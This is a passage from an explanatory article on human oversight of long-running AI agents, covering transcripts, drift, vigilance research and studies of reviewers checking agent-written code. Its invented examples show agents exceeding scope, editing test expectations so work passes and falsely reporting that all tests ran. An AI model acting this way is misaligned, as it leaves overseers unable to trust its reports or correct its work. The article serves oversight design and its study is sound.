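# Dashboards and Visualizations for Human Oversight of Long-Running AI Agents

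## What an overseer of a long-running agent has to work with

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a file editor. Most current agents run on a large language model. The model chooses a step, software carries it out, and the model chooses the next step based on the result. On a single request, such a system can read a code base, change forty files, run the tests and rework whatever failed. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting the agent's mistakes. Overseers mostly see on-screen records of the work rather than the work itself. Dashboards and visualizations arrange those records so that a person can tell when something has gone wrong. Much of what designers know about such displays comes from older monitoring jobs, such as watching a radar scope or running a power plant from a control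 room.

The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it practically as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". This covers runs of forty seconds and runs of eleven days, but the difficulties for the overseer arise in the long ones.

### The parts of a transcript

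The full record of a run is its transcript, which some tools call a trace. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists the usual contents: the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and their outputs. The excerpt below is invented and far shorter than a real one.

| Line | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | The invoice date test fails. Find the cause and fix it. |
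| 2 | Reasoning text | The code may use local time where the test expects UTC. I'll read the date function, correct it, then run all the tests. |
| 3 | Tool call | Read the file of date functions |
| 4 | Result | 84 lines of code; line 31 reads the local clock |
| 5 | Tool call | Edit line 31 |
| 6 | Result | File saved |
| 7 | Tool call | Run the invoice date test |
| 8 | Result | 1 test passed |
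| 9 | Closing message | I fixed the time-zone bug, and all tests pass. |

Line 1 comes from a person and is the only entry that defines the job. Line 2 is text the model writes before it acts. Line 3 is a tool call, a request in a set format that names a tool and what to use it on. The software around the model, known as the harness or scaffold, executes the request and adds the result (line 4) to the model's input, where it influences the next step. Lines 5 to 8 repeat the cycle twice. Line 9 is the message the engineer will read first, and it is wrong because the agent ran only one test, though in line 2 it had intended to run them all. Anyone can catch the error here by looking two lines up, but in a real run the claim and the evidence against it may be hundreds of pages apart.

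### Three records of one run

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) sorts this material into three records. The stated plan is what the agent says it will do, as in line 2. The action log is the sequence of tool calls it made, as in lines 3, 5 and 7. The self-report is the closing message. The agent writes the plan and the self-report, but the harness records each call as it happens, so an overseer can check both of the agent's accounts against the log.

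An agent writes much of the information its operator sees. The two researchers point out that older research on trust in automation did not have to address this, because it assumed that a designer had chosen what the operator would see.

The action log records what the agent requested but seldom why, and a script that the agent writes and then runs may appear as one call, however much the script does. Plans are recorded even less reliably. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 coding sessions and could recover both a plan and a log from only 2,646 of them. Some sessions held two plans, a task list written early and a prose plan written after the agent had read the code, and the two overlapped little. Only 670 sessions contained any entries of the model's "thinking", with a median length of 40 characters, which suggests that the harness had stored summaries. The median session had 59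 actions, while the median self-report made four claims.

### How long agents run and how much they leave behind

Most stretches of agent work are short. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The change was in the longest turns, where the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), a collection of sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, reports almost an hour for the same percentile. The collection has some 2 million tool calls in almost 18,000 sessions, or about 110 per session on average.

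Heavy users can accumulate more than 24 hours of agent work in a day, largely because they run agents side by side. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's own users at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent turns in a day by June. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, or about 46 hours, and more than two thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. These totals combine time across several agents, so they don't show how long any one run lasted.

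Single projects can go on much longer. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents working for 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An earlier effort with dozens of agents took 11 days and used about 6 billion output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word on average). Some agents have no planned end. The always-on agents in Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) sleep most of the time, wake when an event arrives, work for a while without direct supervision, save notes for next time and go back to sleep.

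The "time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task difficulty, though it often appears in discussions of how long agents run. It is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a ten-hour horizon does not imply a ten-hour run. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

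The best-documented example of the size of one transcript is in *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), which examines a run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write the paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents to do parts of the work. Together they generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents. The harness compacted the agent's context eight times, replacing earlier material with a shorter version so that the model could continue. Reading 13 million tokens at 250 words a minute would take roughly 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks.

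### Directing a process without operating it

Engineers call the overseer's role supervisory control. A person sets the goals of an automated process, watches it and steps in when needed, while the automation does the moment-to-moment work. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, divided the supervisor's job into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Pilots using autopilot and refinery operators both work this way. Displays matter so much in these jobs because the supervisor has little other contact with the process. For example, a refinery operator at a console can't feel a valve stick.

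The overseer of an agent may do this monitoring in any of three situations, with different information and different powers in each.

In the first situation, the overseer watches entries arrive live and can interrupt before a mistake grows. AgentGUI, an open-source dashboard for long-running agents (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), supports this with a running feed of activity and a box for redirecting the agent mid-turn. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving every action to active monitoring. That is plausible, but interruptions show only that users were watching at those moments and don't measure what they missed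 at other times. People also tend to become less attentive to rare events the longer they watch.

Perhaps more often, the overseer has been away. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich open their paper with a developer who hands over a task, goes to lunch and comes back to a message. The run may have finished or may still be going. The overseer has to work out quickly what has happened since they left and decide whether to accept the work, correct it or let it continue. The agent's self-report is the most readily available source. Overseers of always-on agents are normally in this position, since much of the work happens while nobody is there.

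The remaining situation is the audit of a finished run. The auditor has the whole transcript and can read it in any order, but can no longer prevent anything the agent did and can only decide what to conclude and whether to use the result. In the research run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, a human operator was on call by chat to clear operational problems and sent 57 messages. The operator needed to know promptly when something was stuck, while the later reviewers wanted to know how the research had unfolded. The reviewers' combined view of the run showed plenty of operational work and manuscript writing but little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses, which they could not have learned from any single transcript entry.

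### Drift, and a worked example

A sudden fault is a step, or a short stretch of steps, that looks wrong beside its neighbours, such as deleting a live database or repeating a failing command two hundred times. An overseer who happens to see one will probably recognise it. Drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal, scope or standards, in steps that each look acceptable. An overseer can detect it only by comparing the agent's current behaviour with a baseline, a fixed reference such as the original instruction or the agent's early behaviour.

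Checking each step only against the previous one can miss gradual drift. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a single step moves the work more than some threshold *t*. A hundred steps of *t*/2 in the same direction would never set it off, but the work would end up 50*t* from where it began. An alarm with the same threshold that measured distance from the starting point would sound at the third step.

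The agent's own plan is a weak baseline for measuring drift, because agents revise plans for good reasons. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps, and that departure from the plan did not predict whether a developer later changed the agent's code. Authors also use the word "drift" loosely. Zhao and colleagues describe an automated manager that detects drift, but the score in their experiment was how many of 15 required files the agent had produced, which measures unfinished work.

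The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. An engineer gives an agent this instruction: "Move the billing service to the new database. Invoices must come out exactly as before. Change only what the move requires, and run the full test suite before you finish." The agent works for six hours.

| Hour | What the agent does | Reason it gives | Files changed so far outside billing |
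|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the tables and rewrites the billing queries | The instruction | 0 |
| 2 | Edits a date function that several services share | Billing tests fail without it | 1 |
| 3 | Changes the accounts service, which the new date function broke | Repairing a side effect | 6 |
| 4 | Alters the expected totals in two invoice tests, each now off by one cent | The new database rounds differently | 6 |
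| 5 | Rewrites how the payments service retries failed charges | Consistency with the new billing code | 15 |
| 6 | Runs only the quick tests and writes its closing message | The full suite is slow | 15 |

The agent's closing message reads, "Billing now runs on the new database. Tests pass. I also made some small consistency improvements." In any one hour, the agent could have given a colleague a somewhat sensible reason for what it was doing. But a comparison with the original instruction shows that the work has spread into two other services and that the agent has rewritten the tests that would have caught changed invoices. The file count in the last column would not have revealed the rewritten tests, because they are in the billing folder. If the agent had instead wiped the invoice table in hour three, that would have been a sudden fault.

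### Scoring an overseer

To tell whether a display helps, researchers need to score how well people oversee an agent with it. The standard method is signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s. Researchers can divide a set of transcripts into segments, some of which contain a real problem, and ask the overseer to report those. The hit rate is the share of problem segments that the overseer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal segments that they report.

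Neither rate means much alone, since someone who reports everything scores a perfect hit rate. The theory separates two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the observer tells problems from normal behaviour, however willing they are to report:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An observer who is guessing has a d′ of 0. The criterion is how much evidence the observer demands before reporting. A common measure of it is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is higher for a more reluctant observer. Some invented scores show the difference:

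| Observer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Overseer B | 0.95 | 0.31 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Overseer A with a better display | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.9 | −0.2 |

Overseer B catches more problems than overseer A because B flags things more readily, but B is no better at recognising problems. A dashboard that marks half of its entries red could make A behave like B, and this would look like an improvement in a study that counted only the problems caught.

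The same calculations apply to software that reads transcripts. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the action log supported agents' claims, then coded 99 of the claims by hand. They coded 63 as unsupported, and the model flagged 26 of those, a hit rate of 0.41. It also flagged 7 of the 36 supported claims, a false-alarm rate of 0.19. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, which is poor, and a c of about 0.5, which means the model tended to accept claims as supported.

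Oversight is harder when problems are rare. If 10 stretches in 1,000 contain a problem, overseer A will catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so only about one report in thirteen is genuine. Drift is also harder to score than a sudden fault, because someone must first decide where the problem begins. An objection to the edited date function in hour two of the billing run counts as a hit if the drift started there, but as a false alarm if it started an hour later.

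## Why people stop noticing during long watches

In psychology, vigilance means staying ready to detect rare events over a long period. Detection usually gets worse as the watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Research on it began with British aircrews who used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines during the Second World War. The crews were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

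### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a blank white dial, on which a six-inch pointer moved one step every second. Observers had to report each time the pointer jumped two steps at once. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that detections fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. Observers still caught roughly three quarters of the double jumps in the second half-hour.

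Mackworth also varied the conditions. Observers who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered completely. Others had a telephone beside them and, an hour into the watch, received one call urging them to try harder. Their detections rose sharply for about half an hour, although waiting for the call had lowered their performance overall. Telling observers to expect more signals while a simulated aircraft crossed a danger zone made no difference. The phone call both interrupted and encouraged the observers, so it is unclear which helped.

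Later researchers found similar curves with flashing lights, tones and radar pips, but the effect may be smaller than its reputation suggests. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) plotted the combined results of 37 studies and concluded that the loss for stationary signals was small, with almost all of it occurring within about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. The first part of the curve is hard to interpret because most experimenters had given their observers little practice and had not measured how well a fresh observer could detect the signal.

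### Which tasks produce the steepest decline

In an influential classification, Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies divided monitoring tasks by whether the observer has to remember what normal looks like. In a successive task, the observer compares each event with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the comparison is present at once, such as two lights that the observer checks for a difference in brightness. Parasuraman reported in 1979 that sensitivity fell over time only when a successive task had a fast stream of events.

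In 1995, See and colleagues tested this by pooling 138 conditions from 42 studies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, gives the averages below. The effect size is the drop in measured sensitivity from the first period of a watch to the last, divided by a measure of the random variation in the scores.

| Comparison | Event rate | Material | Conditions | Effect size |
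|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Low | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous | Low | Symbolic | 1 | 0.00 |
| Simultaneous | High | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | High | Symbolic | 30 | 0.47 |
| Successive | Low | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Successive | Low | Symbolic | 3 | 0.78 |
| Successive | High | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
| Successive | High | Symbolic | 5 | 0.76 |

The overall average loss was 0.71, and the vast majority of conditions showed some decline. When See and colleagues fitted a regression to the same data, it predicted the largest loss, about 1.0, for successive sensory tasks at the highest event rates. In the raw averages, however, the largest loss was in slow simultaneous tasks, where the theory predicts none. That average is based on seven conditions.

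Watching for drift is a successive task with symbolic material. In the billing run, the rewrite of the payments service looks wrong only to an overseer who remembers the instruction to change nothing beyond what the move required. Only eight of the conditions were of this kind. Their effect sizes are higher than the 0.47 for fast simultaneous tasks with symbols, which is a reason, though not a strong one, to keep the instruction on screen beside the agent's current step.

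### Catching fewer problems without judging worse

A hit rate can fall for several reasons, and we can tell some of them apart by measuring sensitivity and criterion. The invented figures below start with overseer A from the previous section and show three ways A's hit rate could drop to 60%.

| Overseer A | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
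| Later, demanding more evidence | 0.60 | 0.03 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Later, ignoring a quarter of the segments | 0.60 | 0.075 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Later, worse at recognising problems | 0.60 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

When A demands more evidence before reporting a problem, A catches 6 of the 10 problems in 1,000 segments instead of 8, and raises about 30 false alarms instead of 99. A's colleagues might well see this as an improvement, but d′ stays at 2.1. If A's mind is elsewhere for a quarter of the segments, the calculated d′ falls, even though A judges as well as before when paying attention.

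Researchers have struggled to tell these cases apart because people in vigilance experiments raise so few false alarms. Suppose an observer raises none, early or late, while the hit rate falls from 80% to 60%. To calculate d′, the researcher has to replace the zero with a small number, and d′ falls by 0.59 whichever number they pick. Yet the observer may only have become more cautious, which would lower the hit rate but couldn't reduce false alarms below zero.

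Thomson, Besner and Smilek used this argument in 2016 to challenge the sensitivity losses reported in modern tasks. They asked people to spot words for four-legged animals and included words for other creatures as near misses to draw more false alarms. When they compared only responses to targets and near misses, the criterion still became stricter but the sensitivity loss disappeared. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied, in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, that the experiment was unsuitable for measuring either change. The floor problem is still real, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, call it a major limitation of current vigilance research.

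A newer method avoids this problem by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people report one at each strength. The curve shifts sideways if the criterion changes and becomes shallower if sensitivity drops. If attention lapses, people miss even some obvious signals, so the top of the curve comes down. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 356 people who judged the gap between two small marks 40 times a minute, against flickering visual noise. They had to remember how wide a gap counted as a signal, and the events came fast, a combination that should be the most likely to reduce sensitivity. Their criterion became stricter and their lapses more frequent, but the data gave decisive evidence against a sensitivity loss. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo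 and Lupiáñez, 2023) had already pointed to the same two changes in data from 553 people on a different task.

Klein and Feltmate, writing before the 2026 study, thought it was unjustified to rule out sensitivity losses in every kind of task. They wanted someone to compare the tasks again, using methods that can't produce the artefact. That is still a fair request, but the average of 0.71 in the older meta-analysis now looks like a poor guide to how much discrimination people lose, because much of what it measured was probably caution and lapses of attention.

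### Depletion, boredom and failing control

One explanation of the decrement, depletion, is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, observers tend to rate these tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic, their stress hormones rise, and in one 40-minute session their ratings of fatigue went up by 120%. The difficulty of the task also matters. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* (2023) describes an experiment in which people had to hold back a habitual key press when a rare item appeared. Their success rate fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks when the task was demanding but stayed at about 65% when it was easy. Boredom alone should have caused a larger decline in the easy version.

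Boredom and mind-wandering accounts propose the opposite, that the observer has too little to do and begins to think about something else. Several studies collected in *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) support them. Off-task thoughts became more frequent as performance declined, and making people more motivated or interested reduced both changes. Depletion has trouble explaining this result and the effect of Mackworth's phone call, since an exhausted resource should not come back because someone becomes more motivated or interested.

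Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise in which attentional capacity stays constant but the control that keeps it on the task weakens, so attention drifts to personal concerns. Performance suffers more on a demanding task because the task leaves less capacity to spare. The account predicts the growing number of lapses that the curve-fitting studies found. But it also predicts that sensitivity will decline when the task is hard, and McCarley and colleagues found no such decline under conditions they had designed to produce it.

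The stricter criterion may have a simpler cause. Experimenters commonly let people practise with frequent signals and then start a watch in which signals are rare. Observers expect too many signals at first, so they report too readily, and they become stricter as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies in which this adjustment accounted for much of the change in criterion. Part of the well-known decline would then come from observers becoming better informed. No single theory covers all the evidence, as Lupiáñez and colleagues also conclude, which is unsurprising because learned caution and wandering attention are so different.

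### Rare problems at any hour

People can become less likely to report an event when it is rare, even without a long watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They worked at their own pace, and they gave up looking sooner when tools were rare.

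Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, suspected that people had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no" and often knew at once that they had made a mistake. When people could correct their previous answer, the effect of rarity disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) responded with a study using harder, more realistic bag images. They found that letting people correct their answers did not solve the problem, and that rarity mainly shifted people's criterion for reporting a target.

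Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added known cases to the ordinary workload of radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in that workload, where cancer is very rare, but 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer.

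Some of this is rational. If a share *p* of segments contains a problem, and missing one costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (k × p)] / d′

For an overseer with a d′ of 2.1, problems in 1% of segments and equal costs (*k* = 1), the best criterion is about 2.2. This overseer would catch only 13% of the problems and raise a false alarm on fewer than one normal segment in a thousand. Someone who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore miss most problems. If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to 0, with 85% of problems caught and false alarms on 15% of normal segments. People rarely adjust all the way to the optimum, but the formula shows why an overseer needs to know the cost of a miss as well as what a problem looks like.

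### Watching automation that is usually right

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less when it has usually been right. The standard experiment comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system handled engine faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Those with constant reliability detected 33% of the automation's failures, compared with 82% for those with varying reliability. When monitoring the engine was their only task, people detected failures well under both conditions.

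Many real systems fail far less often than that, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested a single failure in a 30-minute session, as summarised in the study notes *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*. People who were also steering and managing fuel were worse at detecting the failure than people who ran the engine task by hand, and more of them caught it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only watched the complex engine display did equally well early and late, while those who had only a simple visual vigilance task showed the usual decline.

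Calling this "complacency" makes it sound like a moral failing, which is not always fair. A person with three tasks should spend less time on the one that almost never goes wrong. A low detection rate alone does not show that they checked too rarely, because that depends on how often the automation failed and how much harm a missed failure would do. The designer has the same problem either way, since someone who starts an agent and then turns to other work is in the condition where monitoring was poor. A long run of good results from the agent will make them look less often.

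### Breaks, cues, feedback and planted problems

Breaks have the longest record of success. Mackworth's half-hour of rest fully restored performance but required a second observer for every seat. Shorter pauses may provide much of the same benefit. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes, about a tenth of the watch, markedly reduced both the decline in detections and the slowing of responses. Breaks should help with lapses, but there is less reason to expect them to change the criterion of someone who has correctly learned that problems are rare.

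A cue tells the observer when or where to look. Hitchcock, Warm and colleagues (2003) gave people cues to coming signals in a simulated air-traffic task. People detected signals at a steady rate throughout the watch when the cues were always right, but their detection rate declined when the cues were sometimes wrong, and those with less reliable cues detected fewer signals by the end. Cues are a form of automation, so observers can become complacent and stop examining whatever the cues leave unmarked. False cues also waste observers' time.

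In Mackworth's experiments, telling observers whether each response was right reduced or removed the decline in detection. But feedback can also slow people down, as *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* (2023) reports. The larger problem is that feedback requires someone to know the right answer. An overseer who approves a bad segment of a transcript may not learn of the mistake for weeks, if ever.

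Planted problems have known answers, so people can be told whether they caught them. Airport screening software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener that the threat was fictional and whether they caught it. This technique, called threat image projection, gives screeners feedback and makes threats less rare. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested a related idea by interrupting long stretches of rare targets with short bursts of frequent ones, with feedback on every answer. In the stretches after the bursts, people were more willing to report a target, so they missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms.

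The formula for the best criterion gives a rough estimate of how planted problems affect catches and false alarms. Suppose 1,000 segments contain 10 real problems, and a supervisor adds 100 segments with planted problems, so that 10% of all segments contain a problem. An overseer with a d′ of 2.1 who tries only to minimise errors, and who adjusts fully to the new rate, would catch about 5 of the real problems instead of about 1. False alarms on the normal segments would rise from fewer than 1 to about 18, and the overseer would have a tenth more to read. These figures are calculated from the formula, and people would probably adjust less than it assumes.

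Planted problems must also resemble real ones. In early clock experiments, artificial signals reduced the decline in detection only when they looked similar to the real signals. It is easy to draw a convincing gun in a suitcase, but a convincing case of drift would need many plausible steps. A crude one, such as an agent suddenly deleting a database, would train overseers to look for sudden faults. Planting problems in a live run is also risky, because an overseer who acts on one may halt an agent that was doing nothing wrong. It is safer to plant them in finished transcripts or a practice set. According to studies reviewed in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who train with frequent signals also do better in later sessions, even when signals have become rare.

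### How far this applies to transcripts

Reading a transcript has little in common with watching Mackworth's clock. The double jump lasted only a moment, but a line of a transcript stays where it is and the reader can go back to it. The reader also sets the pace, has to understand what the text means, and may find it interesting. Donald Broadbent, reviewing the field in 1971, concluded that detections do not decline at all when signals stay in view. In experiments by Jack Adams and colleagues with complex displays of 6 to 36 sources, the decline over several hours was small or absent. Observers in those experiments still missed many signals, at about the same rate from start to end.

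Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a laboratory task closer to an overseer's work in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. They told online participants to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds a new set of four three-digit numbers appeared, and participants had to judge whether the numbers were too high overall to be normal activity. The 180 people analysed showed no clear fall in the share of signals they caught over 12 minutes. Their estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, but they also became slightly better at judging the numbers, which partly offset the lapses. Twelve minutes is short, and a fifth of the screens were signals, far more than most overseers will see. Still, the result is evidence against applying a 30-minute limit, or any decline measured with lights and tones, to people whose monitoring involves reading.

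The classic decrement therefore poses little risk to an audit of a finished run. A live feed that scrolls at the agent's speed is more like the clock test, especially if entries disappear before the overseer has dealt with them. Attention should lapse in both, because people's minds also wander when they read. In self-paced reading, these lapses may show up as skimmed pages, which readers can return to only if they notice that they skimmed.

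The rare-target effect should carry over best to agent oversight, because people showed it while working at their own pace on images that stayed in view, and radiologists showed it in their normal jobs. An auditor who has read forty clean transcripts is likely to read the next one faster and accept odder things in it. Complacency should carry over too, at least when the overseer has other work. However, the flight-simulator figures of 33% and 82% come from one arrangement of tasks, so they don't predict how well someone would monitor a coding agent.

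Neither line of research covers the case where the overseer doesn't know what the problem will look like. Mackworth's observers knew what a double jump was, and baggage screeners have a list of forbidden objects. In hour four of the billing run, the agent changes two expected totals by one cent and gives a reason. Even a rested engineer with the right criterion could read that entry as a sensible repair. Finding out how often that happens requires experiments in which people review agents' actual work.

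## What reviewers of agent work check and what they miss

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 36 people who could program in Python. Each person used a coding agent to complete six short tasks, and each task called for one function, such as one that totals a member's charges and refunds. Participants asked the agent for the code and could then read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. Before submitting a function, they had to get it past automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality.

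The researchers controlled the agent's initial output. The code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect, such as returning an empty result, which made the checks fail and triggered a comment exposing the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. For instance, one function that totaled charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the total would not have been zero.

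Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%. Nine of 12 people caught the ignored refunds, but only one of 12 caught a function that merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers picked. The six self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who seldom did.

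The 39% is a hit rate, and Dissanayake and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for the correct tasks, so it doesn't show how well participants distinguished defective tasks from correct ones. It may also be a poor guide to how reviewers perform in real work. Four of every six tasks contained a defect, which should have made participants suspicious, but missing one had no consequences, and at least one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason.

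### Where the checking stopped

To see why people missed the others, the researchers reconstructed each case from the participant's messages, test runs and edits.

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
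| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant made at least one check beyond the required ones. But in 29 of the 43 failures, they never examined a specific requirement. They reran the example that came with the task or asked the agent to check its code, which relied on the agent to find its own mistakes. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper-case and lower-case letters, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail.

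A clearer display of test results would have prevented few of the 43 failures. Apart from the code itself, evidence of the defect appeared on screen in only nine, and in four of those the participant understood it but failed to fix the defect. In the other 34, reviewers needed a prompt to ask the right question, such as a list of requirements that no test had covered. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar but did not try it.

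The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the second round, after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had done. Participants made extra checks about as often as before (in 91% of cases), but more of those checks produced revealing evidence, and participants read the evidence better. The gains in recognising and fixing defects are statistically supported, but the gain in producing evidence could be chance. One participant failed a task that had seemed to go well and concluded that there might be a trap in the questions. The study had no comparison group that went without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that kind of suspicion and how much from getting used to the work.

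### Confidence, time and eye movements

Asking reviewers how sure they were would not have caught the bad reviews in this experiment. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). Average confidence in the first round was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had missed it. Seeing their first-round results did not make their confidence match their performance in the second round.

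Asking reviewers how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better, but only when each answer was compared with the same person's other answers. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who rated themselves highly overall were not detectably more thorough than others. However, the reviewers gave these ratings after the task, so finding a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

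The same problem affects the link with time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing and retesting the code, so the figures don't show that participants who missed the defect would have caught it with five more minutes. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62% against 43%), which fits with their stopping to read and think. Typing speed and cursor movement made no difference, so software that measured engagement by counting clicks would have been little help in telling the two kinds of task apart.

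The researchers also gave participants smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Across all the cases, people's eyes made fewer stops per minute on defects they fixed than on those they didn't (147 against 167). But the 16 people with one success and one failure made more stops per minute on their successes. The watch data did not distinguish between the three kinds of task or between successes and failures, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. Averages over a whole task can hide short lapses, so better sensing might still find a useful signal, but these results don't justify a dashboard that warns overseers when their attention has slipped.

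### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they noticed their own carelessness only when something went visibly wrong, and one recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". The experiment let the researchers see how long people stay more careful after such an error.

A blatant failure seemed to have no overall effect on how well people caught silent defects, since they caught about the same share before it as after. But participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after the blatant failure, compared with 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The 24 cases come from twelve people and the 11 from six. A test that accounted for repeated cases from the same person gave a p-value of 0.046, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

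Another reason for doubt is that detection later fell to 9%. If a failure makes people more alert and the effect then wears off, detection should return to its level before the failure, about 39%. Perhaps one good result reassures people so much that they check less than they did at the start, but chance is at least as likely an explanation in a group of six. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

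### The shortcuts developers take

People at work choose their own tasks and have deadlines, which a laboratory can't easily copy. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers described four forms of oversight:

- **Control in advance.** They wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete.
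- **Planning together.** They drafted a plan with the agent and cut the job into pieces small enough to test.
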